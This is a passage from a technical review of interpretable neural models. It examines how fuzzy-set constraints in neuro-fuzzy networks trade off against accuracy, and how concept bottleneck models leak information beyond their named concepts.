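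Khaled and colleagues report average scores of 0.115 for the evenly spaced sets and 2.610 for the clustered ones, and conclude that the evenly spaced sets are more distinct. But 1/(1 + *S*) cannot exceed 1, so 2.610 must be some other quantity. If it is the distance *S* itself, the clustered sets would be further apart, which would not support the conclusion. Their plots are better evidence for it, because they show heavy overlap among the clustered sets.

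The possibility measure is the safest of the three for words that divide up a scale, such as "low" and "high", but it is too strict for words that are meant to nest. Every very hot day is also hot, so "hot" and "very hot" have a possibility of 1, even though people have no trouble using both.

### Memberships that sum to one

Designers can avoid the search for a suitable width by requiring that, at every value *x*,

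Σ *Aᵢ*(*x*) = 1,

and that each set have at least one full member. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, call this a Ruspini partition. If the sets are also convex, no more than two of them overlap at any value, so their memberships there are *a* and 1 − *a*. The larger of the two is at least 0.5, which guarantees coverage at that level. The smaller is at most 0.5, which keeps the possibility measure from going any higher.

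The heater's original straight-sided sets form such a partition, but Gaussians only approximate one. With three Gaussians of width 0.21, the memberships sum to 0.99 where neighbours cross and 1.12 at the centre of the middle one.

Requiring memberships to sum to one also leaves fewer numbers to adjust in training. Three separate trapezoids have four corners each, so they need twelve numbers. When memberships sum to one, neighbouring sets share corners, and Bodenhofer and Bauer show that four numbers in increasing order are enough. Destercke and colleagues use triangles with flat-topped sets at the two ends, which need only one number per set. Having fewer numbers to adjust may reduce accuracy, though Bodenhofer and Bauer do not think a painful loss is inevitable.

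A partition can meet all these conditions even when its labels don't match how people use the words. Suppose tuning moved the peak of "mild" from 20 °C to 11 °C, while "cold" still began to fall at 10 °C and "hot" still reached 1 at 30 °C. If the neighbouring curves adjusted so that the memberships summed to one, overlap and coverage would remain acceptable. But a room at 15 °C would be mild to degree 0.79 and hot to degree 0.21, although few people would call it hot at all.

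To detect such drift, designers need a record of what people meant by the words. Alonso and colleagues describe an index, by Gacto and colleagues, that compares the tuned sets with the initial ones. It combines how far each curve has moved, how much its shape has changed and how similar its area is to the original. The index depends on the quality of the initial sets, so it is most useful when someone who knows the subject drew them.

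### Matching the order of the words

Bodenhofer and Bauer wanted to derive these conditions from how people use words, instead of adopting them as rules of thumb. In their account, people know how "small", "medium" and "large" relate to each other before they know any numbers. They call a variable interpretable if every such relation between the words also holds between the corresponding fuzzy sets.

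The simplest relation is order. To compare two fuzzy sets, Bodenhofer and Bauer first define "at least *A*" and "at most *A*":

at least *A*: the sup of *A*(*y*) over all *y* ≤ *x*

at most *A*: the sup of *A*(*y*) over all *y* ≥ *x*.

Set *A* comes before set *B* if, at every point, membership in "at least *B*" is no higher than membership in "at least *A*", and membership in "at most *A*" is no higher than membership in "at most *B*".

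Gaussians of unequal width can violate this order even when their centres follow it, as a plot by Mencar shows. Suppose a heater has only two sets, "cold" with centre 0.2 and width 0.3, and "hot" with centre 0.7 and width 0.1. The curves cross between the centres at a height of 0.46, which is within an overlap limit of 0.5. They cross again at 0.95, and above that point "cold" has the higher membership. At 1, the hottest temperature, "cold" has a membership of 0.029 and "hot" 0.011. Because the output is a weighted average, the rule for cold rooms then gets 72% of the weight, and the heater runs at nearly three quarters of full power. Giving the two sets the same width removes the second crossing.

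Order alone is a weak requirement. Bodenhofer and Bauer concede that all three words could refer to the same fuzzy set without violating it. They add other relations that speakers take for granted. For example, nothing is both "small" and "at least medium", and "small or medium" means the same as "at most medium". They prove that if each set has at least one full member, the sets preserve all the relations exactly when they are in order, are convex and have memberships that sum to one.

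The proof depends on how "and" is calculated. Bodenhofer and Bauer use the Łukasiewicz conjunction, in which "*A* and *B*" has the value max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0). At 15 °C, the heater's original sets make the room cold to degree 0.5 and mild to degree 0.5, so it is "cold and mild" to degree 0, as the relations require. If "and" meant the smaller of the two memberships, the result would be 0.5, and it could be 0 everywhere only if the sets did not overlap. Many fuzzy systems use the smaller membership, or the product, to calculate firing strengths. For those systems, the argument that memberships must sum to one is less compelling, although the condition still guarantees the levels of overlap and coverage.

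### Variables that already have a meaning

Bodenhofer and Bauer follow Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, in defining a linguistic variable as having five parts: a name, a grammar, the words that the grammar allows, a range of values, and a mapping from words to fuzzy sets. The constraints restrict the mapping and, when they limit the number of sets, the list of words. They don't ensure that the reader understands the name. "High" is informative in a rule about temperature because the reader already knows what temperature is.

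The variable can be derived from raw measurements. Khaled and colleagues replaced several sensor readings with quantities such as the osmotic pressure difference across a membrane, calculated from concentration and temperature. This reduced the number of inputs, and engineers in the field already knew what a high osmotic pressure difference meant.

The hidden units of an ordinary neural network have no such names. In the rotated French-and-code layer, for example, one unit can be equally active on both kinds of text. Someone could define "low", "medium" and "high" for that unit with sets that are convex, in order and sum to one, but a reader still could not tell from a rule beginning "if the unit is high" whether the text was French or code.

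## Training neuro-fuzzy networks with constrained fuzzy sets, and the accuracy lost

Neuro-fuzzy networks are convenient for measuring how much accuracy is lost to shape constraints. Their inputs usually have names already, and they are small enough to train many times with and without the constraints. The reported losses are usually small, but some of the smallest come from comparisons that changed other things besides the constraint.

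### Correcting and merging the sets

The most direct method lets gradient descent adjust the curves, then moves them back within set limits if they have gone outside them. In the heater example, the centres of the three Gaussians are half the range apart. If neighbouring sets must cross at a membership between 0.4 and 0.6, the curves' common width has to stay between about 0.185 and 0.247 of the range. When a training step widens the curves to 0.30, the correction resets them to 0.247, and the next step starts from there.

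Another way to limit overlap is to merge sets on the same variable that are too similar. Merging can also shorten the rule base, because rules that differed only in the merged sets become duplicates.

For the desalination problem, Khaled and colleagues merged similar fuzzy sets in a network whose sets came from a clustering algorithm. They tried similarity thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The threshold strongly affected how many sets disappeared but had little effect on the error. At their chosen threshold of 0.65, merging removed about 30 sets on average. One possible reason for the small loss of accuracy is that each rule's output was a linear formula in the inputs, and much of the network's accuracy could come from these formulas whatever the sets looked like.

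### Penalties, and the models that no penalty weight selects

De Oliveira put the constraints into the loss instead. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, give the general form as

*J* + *K*₁*J*₁ + *K*₂*J*₂,

where *J* is the prediction error, *J*₁ and *J*₂ measure violations of coverage and distinguishability, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are weights chosen in advance. Ordinary backpropagation can minimise this sum as long as all three terms have derivatives. Because coverage and distinguishability conflict, the designer has to balance the two penalties against each other as well as against accuracy.

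A weighted sum also has a geometric limitation. Suppose only three models are available:

| Model | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 |

A, B and C are all on the Pareto front because none is worse than another on both error and violation. Adding the violation, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, to the error gives totals of 0.10 + λ for A, 0.24 + 0.5λ for B and 0.30 for C. B has a lower total than A only if λ is above 0.28, and a lower total than C only if λ is below 0.12. No weight meets both conditions, so minimising the sum never selects B. A designer who could tolerate a violation of up to 0.5 would end up with C, which has a higher error than B.

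On a plot of error against violation, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ, and lines closer to the origin have lower totals. The line joining A and C passes between B and the origin, so A or C has a lower total than B whatever the value of λ. A front with such a dent is called non-convex. Setting a limit on the violation and minimising the error within it would find B.

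### Searching for many compromises at once

Evolutionary algorithms avoid having to weight the objectives against each other by keeping a population of models that balance them differently. They combine and randomly alter the models, then favour those that no other model beats on every objective. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, used three objectives: low error, few rules, and fuzzy sets close to the originals.

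Their index of closeness to the original sets, GM3M, is the geometric mean of three scores:

GM3M = ∛(δ · γ · ρ).

For triangular sets, δ is 1 minus the ratio of the distance the peak has moved to the largest distance allowed. To calculate γ, the ratio of the triangle's left side to its right side is taken before and after tuning, and the smaller ratio is divided by the larger. Similarly, ρ is the smaller of the triangle's areas before and after tuning divided by the larger. Each score is the worst value among the sets, so several good sets cannot offset one that is badly distorted.

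Suppose tuning moves the peak of the heater's "mild" set from 20 °C to 22 °C and leaves its feet at 10 °C and 30 °C. The method allows the peak to move by up to 5 degrees, so δ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The left side is now 12 degrees wide and the right side is 8. Their ratio has risen from 1 to 1.5, so γ is 0.67. The area has not changed, so ρ is 1. If no other set has moved, the index is ∛0.4, or about 0.74.

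Gacto and colleagues tested the method 30 times on each of nine regression datasets. They started with three or five evenly spaced triangular sets per variable, whose memberships summed to one, and built the initial rules from the data. The comparison method tuned the sets and selected rules for accuracy alone. Even the most accurate models from the three-objective search had fewer rules and sets closer to the originals than the comparison method's models, and their error on new data was significantly lower. In an example from one dataset, the model closest to the original sets had an index near 1, yet its test error was about 37% lower than that of the untuned rules.

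Adding objectives improved accuracy, even though a perfect search for accuracy alone would be at least as accurate on the training data, because it could choose any model that the other search could. The accuracy-only search must therefore have stopped at poorer solutions, overfitted the training data, or both. Gacto and colleagues favour the first explanation. Tuning many curves at once is difficult, and a population that keeps models for several different reasons stays more varied, which gives the algorithm more routes to a good solution. When they only selected rules and left the curves unchanged, the two kinds of search were equally accurate, which fits this explanation because selecting rules is an easier problem.

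The comparison does not isolate the effect of the index, because the best-performing algorithm also restarted when the population became too uniform, avoided combining similar models and gradually concentrated on the more accurate ones. Gacto and colleagues credit these changes as well as the extra objectives. The experiments do show that keeping sets near their original meanings need not reduce accuracy when the alternative is an imperfect search.

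Each run evaluated 100,000 candidate models, which takes a lot of computation. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (Hostetter and Chi, 2025) mentions another evolutionary method for which a single run can take several hours, and rules out such methods for networks that learn by trial and error.

### Alternating between accuracy and separation

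X-ANFIS, the method that Khaled and colleagues propose, tries to get the same benefit from gradient descent. It modifies ANFIS, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, which is the standard network of this kind. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Hold the curves fixed and calculate the rule outputs that best fit the data.
2. Hold the rule outputs fixed and move the curves' centres and widths to reduce the error.
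3. Hold the widths fixed and move the centres so that each pair of neighbouring sets approaches a target distance.

The distance *S* combines the differences between the sets' centres and widths. Its target is between 0.4 and 0.5, on inputs rescaled from 0 to 1. The third step does not change the widths because narrowing the curves could open gaps in coverage. Training stops when the error on held-out data no longer improves.

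Khaled and colleagues compared three five-rule networks on nine datasets: conventional ANFIS, X-ANFIS, and a network trained on a weighted sum of the error and the squared departures from the target distance. They trained the third network on each dataset with 500 different weightings of those two terms. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in the output that a model predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

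| Dataset | ANFIS | Weighted sum, best of 500 | X-ANFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Bike hire, daily | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Bike hire, hourly | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Power plant | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
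| Steel industry energy | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

X-ANFIS lost 0.02 or less on every dataset except airfoil noise, where it lost 0.13. The average distance between neighbouring sets was 0.50 on every dataset, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 for conventional ANFIS. If these figures are right, five-rule networks can usually have well-separated sets with little loss of accuracy.

### Does the weighted sum fail because the front is non-convex?

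Khaled and colleagues attribute the poor results in the middle column to the shape of the front. Because the error has many local minima as a function of the centres and widths, they conclude that a weighted sum can reach only part of the front. Their evidence is that X-ANFIS found models better than any on the front traced by the 500 weighted-sum networks. On the power-plant data, those networks reached an average distance above 0.25 only when *R*² fell below 0.8.

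X-ANFIS's power-plant model beat all the weighted-sum models on accuracy and at least matched them on average distance. If its individual pairs are as close to the target as their average, its weighted total is lower than theirs at every weight, and gradient descent on the weighted sum failed to find a model with a lower total. A dent in the front cannot explain that failure, because a model in a dent, like B, has a higher weighted total than some other model at every weight.

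The range of weights may be part of the reason. Five sets on each of four inputs make 16 neighbouring pairs. At the distances that conventional ANFIS produced, even the smallest weight, 0.01, gives a total penalty of about 0.024, which is about eight times the prediction error of about 0.003. With a small enough weight, the results should approach those of conventional ANFIS, but the best weighted-sum network stopped at 0.84. The largest weights should have made the penalty dominate the loss, but on the superconductivity data no network got beyond an average distance of 0.17.

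When steps are small, alternating between moving the centres to reduce the error and moving them towards the target distance also has nearly the same effect as taking one step on a weighted sum. The ratio of the two step sizes acts as the weight. X-ANFIS's advantage may come from the frozen widths, or from limiting the size of each gradient separately. The front may still be non-convex, but this experiment does not establish that.

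### Gaussian and Cauchy curves

In this comparison, conventional ANFIS used Gaussian curves and X-ANFIS used Cauchy curves, 1/(1 + ((*x* − *c*)/γ)²), which have much longer tails. The difference in curve shape therefore affects the comparison between the first and last columns of the table, but not the one between X-ANFIS and the weighted sum, which both used Cauchy curves.

Khaled and colleagues chose the Cauchy curve because it allows training to start from narrow sets. With 30 rules on the power-plant data, Gaussian networks reached an *R*² of about 0.94 from starting widths of 0.25 or more, but only about −3.9 from widths of 0.0625 or less. Cauchy networks reached about 0.94 from every starting width. The researchers attribute the Gaussian networks' failure to a factor of 1/*s*³ in the gradient, which grows as the width *s* shrinks. But other factors shrink at the same time, and the steepest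 slope of a single curve with respect to its width grows only as 1/*s*, for both Gaussian and Cauchy curves.

The tails are a better explanation, which Khaled and colleagues also mention. A Gaussian's membership eight widths from its centre is about 10⁻¹⁴, while a Cauchy curve's is about 0.015. A rule that multiplies four such Gaussian memberships has a firing strength of about 10⁻⁵⁶, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks. An input far from every rule then activates none of them, and the weighted average is undefined because its weights are all zero.

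On the power-plant data, the two shapes performed almost equally from ordinary starting widths, so the change of curve probably hides little of the loss there. Its effect on the airfoil-noise data is less certain. In *SoftTri*, Sarani, Ardakanian and Mousavi (2026) trained networks with 243 rules on that dataset and changed only the shape of the curves. *R*² was 0.47 with triangles, 0.55 with Gaussians and 0.63 with triangles with smoothed corners. They used a single random seed and did not test Cauchy curves, but these differences are comparable in size to X-ANFIS's loss of 0.13. Training conventional ANFIS with Cauchy curves on all nine datasets would show how much of each change in accuracy comes from the constraint.

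Long tails also affect readability. A Gaussian's membership is about 0.01 at three widths from the centre, while a Cauchy curve's is 0.10. With Cauchy curves, a temperature that is plainly cold still belongs noticeably to "hot", so the rule for hot rooms has some influence on the output.

### How far apart are the sets?

The reported distance of 0.50 is hard to reconcile with the description of the method. Five centres between 0 and 1 have four gaps that add up to at most 1, so the average gap is at most 0.25. The remaining distance would have to come from differences in width. With evenly spaced centres, neighbouring widths would have to differ by about 0.43, for example by alternating between 0.10 and 0.53. Such sets would meet the target, but neighbouring Cauchy curves would cross at a membership of about 0.86, so the sets would hardly be distinct. The third step of training cannot produce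 these differences in width, because it moves only the centres.

Khaled and colleagues write that they kept both the centres and the widths between 0 and 1, which would keep the centres inside the range of the data. If the centres could lie outside it, four gaps of 0.5 would span twice that range and leave some words without any typical value.

Averaging over all ten pairs of sets, not just neighbours, would fit the five-rule results, since five evenly spaced sets of equal width would then score exactly 0.5. But the researchers describe an average over neighbouring sets. The same all-pairs calculation for ten sets gives 0.41, while they also report about 0.50 for a ten-rule network. Without an explanation, the reported figure is weak evidence that the sets are easy to tell apart.

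The ten-rule experiment gives another reason for caution about the average distance, which can be the same for evenly and unevenly spaced sets. Khaled and colleagues compared X-ANFIS with a weighted-sum network that had the same average distance. In the plots, X-ANFIS's sets were almost evenly spaced, while the other network's were bunched in some places and left gaps in others.

Khaled and colleagues found that with 50 rules they had to give up either coverage or the meaning of the sets, though they report no figures. Each rule has its own set on every input, so 50 rules require 50 sets on a range of limited length. Neighbouring centres can then be only about 0.02 apart on average, and people don't have 50 ordinary words for an input such as temperature. Khaled and colleagues conclude that the number of rules, not inputs, was the obstacle, because the superconductivity data had 81 inputs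 and caused no such problem. Their conclusion holds for the sets on each input, but a rule with 81 conditions is also unreadable, and the study deliberately did not address rule length.

### Leaving an expert's sets fixed

The simplest constraint is to keep the fuzzy sets fixed during training. Khaled and colleagues' desalination study used three inputs to predict how much water passes through a membrane, with fixed sets for "low", "medium" and "high". They removed the rules that rarely fired, leaving 15 of the possible 27, and fitted only the rule outputs. Each output was a linear formula in the three inputs, fitted with a penalty on large coefficients.

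The average absolute error was 1.986 with the first setting of that penalty. A search over 100 settings reduced it to 0.486, slightly below the 0.49 of the network with clustered and merged sets. The fuzzy sets did not move, so "low" meant the same thing in every rule throughout training.

The printed rules suggest that the two errors may be in different units, so the apparent match in accuracy is uncertain. When every input is at its average, the fixed-set rules give outputs between −0.56 and 0.59, while the clustering rules give 10.5 to 14.2. Membrane flow in litres per square metre per hour cannot be negative, so the fixed-set network appears to predict standardised flow. If so, its error of 0.486 is about half a standard deviation, and the fixed sets may have reduced accuracy considerably more than the comparison suggests. Only four of the clustering network's 18 listed rules are distinct,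 so that network was also simpler than the list implies.

### Fuzzy rules in larger networks

A fixed grid becomes impractical with many inputs, because three fuzzy sets on each of 30 inputs give about 200 trillion possible rules. *KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by adding memberships where a conventional neuro-fuzzy network multiplies them. Each hidden unit is one rule, and the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Layers of these units can be stacked into a deeper network.

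Two penalties are meant to keep the rules readable. The first pushes a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each input of each rule, towards 0 or 1. The second penalises rules that fire on the same examples. In tests, the penalties shortened the rules on all five datasets, by up to 64% on a spam-detection task. The mask penalty alone does not favour short rules, though. Like Oskin's penalty on half-active units, it is zero at both ends of the range, so a rule that fully uses every input satisfies it as well as a rule that uses only two.

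KANFIS had competitive accuracy. It classified about 94% of messages correctly on spam detection, compared with 92% for a conventional network. On the power-plant data, the simpler of its two versions had a typical error of 3.95, compared with 4.19 for the conventional network and 4.00 for ANFIS. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy, however, from 99.1% to 94.7% on a breast-cancer dataset.

The rules can still mislead a reader. One rule from the power-plant model applies when "exhaust vacuum is low and ambient pressure is medium and humidity is high". The network calculates the rule's strength as 2.96 times the first membership plus 0.14 times the second plus 0.16 times the third. If the vacuum is fully low and the other two conditions are completely false, the rule still reaches 91% of its maximum strength. A reader who takes "and" in its usual sense would expect the rule not to fire.

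Yong and colleagues support their reading of the rules with references to physics and medicine, but one of the medical rules contradicts its explanation. They explain that advanced age increases risk, yet the rule's coefficient is negative, so high age lowers the score for high risk. Other rules may offset this effect, but then the rule cannot be read by itself. The penalties also don't limit the overlap or coverage of the fuzzy sets, and each rule has its own curves, so "high" may mean different things in different rules.

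Hostetter and Chi include a coverage requirement. When a value belongs too weakly to every set on its variable, the network adds a new set. It then delays further additions so that training has time to find rules that use the new set. Gradient descent adjusts both the curves and the choice of sets in each rule's condition. Hostetter and Chi also propose a way to set very weak rules to exactly zero, so that a reader might have to consider only three active rules out of 2,056.

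They connected such networks to convolutional networks, which process images, and trained them to play scenarios from the video game *Doom*. The coverage requirement works on any number the convolutional network produces, whether or not anyone knows what the number represents.

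## Concept bottleneck models: tying units to named concepts

A fuzzy set can define "high" precisely, but the reader must already know which quantity the word describes. Concept bottleneck models address this by training each unit of one layer to match a concept that people have named and labelled in the training images, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill". The prediction can depend on the image only through that layer. A reader can then check an explanation such as "the bird has a red wing and a hooked bill" against the photograph, provided that each unit encodes only the concept it is named after, but units often encode other information as well.

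### The two stages and how to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image classifiers into concept bottleneck models by resizing one layer. An encoder *g* maps the input *x* to predicted concepts *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a predictor *f* maps the concepts to a label *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). The predictor is often linear, because people can read a linear model's weights directly. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

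*L*(*ŷ*, *y*) + λ Σ *Lⱼ*(*ĉⱼ*, *cⱼ*),

where *y* is the correct label, *cⱼ* is the correct value of concept *j*, and each *L* measures an error. The layout is a hard constraint, since nothing reaches the label without passing through the concept units. The match between a unit and its name is only a soft constraint, and λ sets how much a mismatch costs.

Sequential training fits the encoder to the concept labels, freezes it, and then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs. Independent training fits the encoder in the same way but trains the predictor on the concept labels themselves. A sequentially trained predictor can therefore learn to compensate for the encoder's systematic errors, such as often missing a hooked bill. An independently trained predictor isn't exposed to those errors during training, so it is less accurate when the encoder makes mistakes but more accurate when a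 person corrects them.

The main practical advantage of the design is that people can correct the model's concepts by hand. If the model mistakes a flaw in the X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices can set that concept to zero, and the predictor recalculates the diagnosis.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the three training methods on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 species in the 11,788 photographs of the CUB bird dataset, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error in the grade.

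| Training | X-ray grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Labels only | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The last row is a network of the same shape trained without concepts. Its concept error comes from linear probes, simple models that predict each concept from the finished network's activations. The bottleneck did not increase task error on the X-rays, and it added 2.4 percentage points on the birds with joint training. It also reduced error when the background was misleading. One version of the bird task gave each species its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network's error in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

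To simulate corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, and independently trained models benefited most. The exception was a joint X-ray model with a low λ of 0.01, whose grades became slightly worse when it was given the true concepts.

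The bird labels make the results look better than they would be in the field. Individual annotations were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird in a species the majority label. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wing". A unit can then score well on "black wing" by recognising a crow from its bill. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) mapped which pixels influenced each concept in models for the same two tasks. The maps suggested that the units often did not rely on the relevant part of the image, whichever way they were trained.

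### How a concept unit leaks

A concept unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the exact number can carry information that the unit's name does not. Suppose a model has one concept, "red wing", and is given equal numbers of photographs of male cardinals and male summer tanagers. Both have red wings, so the correct value is always 1 and does not distinguish the species. But if the unit outputs 0.9 for cardinals and 0.7 for tanagers, a predictor that splits the values at 0.8 gets every species right. The concept accuracy is still 100%, because both values count as "red wing". The explanation would be that the model called the bird a tanager because of its red wing, which cannot be the reason, since cardinals have red wings too.

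Joint training encourages this code. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a unit that outputs 1 for every bird has no concept loss, but the predictor can't tell the species apart, so the species loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Outputs of 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other add an average concept loss of 0.23 and let the species loss approach zero. This lowers the total loss even at λ = 1, and at the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the weighted concept loss is only about 0.002. Sequential training doesn't push the encoder toward this code. But if red wings are harder to see on tanagers, the unit's outputs for them may be lower anyway, and the predictor can learn to use the difference.

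If a person now corrects the unit to its true value of 1, the predictor outputs "cardinal" every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The low-λ X-ray model may have failed for this reason.

Information in a concept unit beyond its named concept is called concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a measure that later work has adopted:

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

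Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information *I* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the predicted value completely determines the species even though the true concept gives no information about it, so the leakage is 1. A companion measure compares pairs of concepts to detect, for example, a "red wing" unit that also gives information about the shape of the bill.

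Leakage is visible in trained models. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) plots the values of a unit named "athletic performance" in a news classifier. Early in training, the values for articles about food, music and technology formed clearly separate groups, although nothing about athletics distinguishes those topics.

### Binary values and concept vectors

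The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the predictor sees it. In the example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, which removes the code but also the ability to tell the species apart. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses on CUB in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, where their unconstrained network reached 91.9%. The leakage column is a score for surplus information within individual concepts, and lower is better. The last two columns show the same models with an extra training term that limits information.

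| Concept layer | Accuracy | Leakage | Accuracy with term | Leakage with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, joint | 65.0% | 4.3 | 65.5% | 2.6 |
| Binary, independent | 64.4% | 3.8 | 69.1% | 3.7 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 4.7 | 72.6% | 2.0 |
| Vectors | 75.9% | 8.7 | 77.3% | 6.1 |

With joint training, binary values lowered accuracy by 5.8 points and barely reduced the leakage score. One possible explanation is that a binary unit can still convey extra information through its errors. If a unit output "no red wing" for every tanager, its concept accuracy would fall, but it would still pass on information about the species. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, binary values lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

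Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector rather than a single number. The network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the image, then mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. This recovers accuracy, but a vector can hold far more information unrelated to the concept. In the table, a version trained to respond well to corrections gained 5.1 points over the soft joint model and had nearly twice the leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found a similar leakage ratio with different measures in a single training run, with 0.098 for vectors and 0.052 for the plain bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embedding models may be less interpretable than the original bottleneck models because their vectors can hold this extra information.

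Vectors do make corrections safer. When a person sets "red wing" to present, the model uses the "present" vector, which the network computed from the image and which can therefore still differ between cardinals and tanagers. The correction doesn't ruin the prediction, but the label "red wing" still doesn't describe the information that decided it.

A low leakage score does not guarantee a useful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* gives the energy-based bottleneck a score of nearly zero because that architecture predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

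### Penalties on leaked information

The extra term in Galliamov and colleagues' table comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping what is relevant to a task and discarding the rest. Their method, CIBM, trains the network to increase

*I*(*Z*; *C*) + *I*(*C*; *Y*) − β *I*(*X*; *C*),

where *X* is the image, *Z* the encoder's internal representation, *C* the concept layer and *Y* the label. The last part penalises concept units for keeping details of the image, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large network, so the method uses estimates and bounds.

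On CUB, the term reduced leakage and raised accuracy in every row of the table. With the term, correcting groups of concepts in random order also raised accuracy steadily, whereas without it the soft joint model's accuracy dipped partway through. The benefit was less consistent on AwA2, where the term lowered the accuracy of several models by up to 1.3 points.

The penalty term may not work for the intended reason. Galliamov and colleagues found that some ordinary bottleneck models kept less information about the image than models trained with the penalty, which is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful details indiscriminately. Their tests of six values of β were also inconclusive. The measured drop in leakage is good evidence that the method helps, but the theory does not yet explain the drop.

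Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage more directly in their model, f-CBM. For each concept, they estimate how much information the predicted values carry about the label and how much the true values carry, then add the squared difference to the loss. They also replace the linear predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept's effect on each label. Because the curves can fit nonlinear effects, the model gains less from encoding extra information about the label in the concept values, and people can still inspect the curves.

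On a task with four news categories, adding the penalty reduced average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Of the four methods compared, f-CBM was the only one whose accuracy rose consistently as more concepts were corrected. Accuracy fell much more in a harder test with 15 of the CUB species, where f-CBM reached 79.3% and the unconstrained model 91.3%. The other bottleneck models did worse than f-CBM, at 66% to 70%.

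Total leakage can be large even when each concept leaks little. The complete f-CBM's leakage score averaged 0.005 per concept on the news task, which had 195 concepts. If every concept leaked that much and no two leaks overlapped, the leaks would together carry about 98% of the information in the label. They probably overlap a good deal, but the total can't be determined from a per-concept average.

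### When the list of concepts is incomplete

In the bird example, adding the concept "crest" would remove the need for a code, because cardinals have a crest and summer tanagers do not. But lists of concepts are rarely complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a model with an incomplete list needs some leakage to be accurate, and that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

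Espinosa Zarlenga's main example uses only 22 of the CUB concepts. A strict bottleneck with only those 22 units, trained independently, reached 47.6% species accuracy. A model with the same 22 units and 500 unnamed ones reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were about as good. The larger model was trained with an additional loss for errors when all 22 concepts are set to their true values, which teaches the predictor to respond properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five most heavily weighted units for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those in the strict bottleneck, about the same overlap as between two strict bottlenecks with different random starts. Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched.

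This is a fair answer to the charge that leakage always ruins corrections, but it is less convincing on readability. The five largest weights may match while hundreds of smaller ones on unnamed units account for the 26 points of extra accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a strict bottleneck with the same list explains no more and predicts much worse.

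Correcting only some of a model's mistakes about concepts can still make its prediction worse. Suppose a species' identity depends on whether its wing and tail have the same colour, and the model mistakes both for red when both are black. The predicted colours match, so the prediction is right. Correcting the wing alone makes it wrong, and correcting the tail as well makes it right again. If the two mistakes usually occur together, correcting only wings will lower the model's average accuracy.

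Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The unnamed units should hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and each concept's information should sit in the part that a correction changes. In reply, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can increase the error by any amount even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. They also found that the loss based on correcting every concept did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Adding a penalty that applies whenever one more correction raises the error made such harm much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy. Partial corrections are the more realistic test because people checking a model with hundreds of concepts will seldom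 correct them all.

### Concepts suggested by language models

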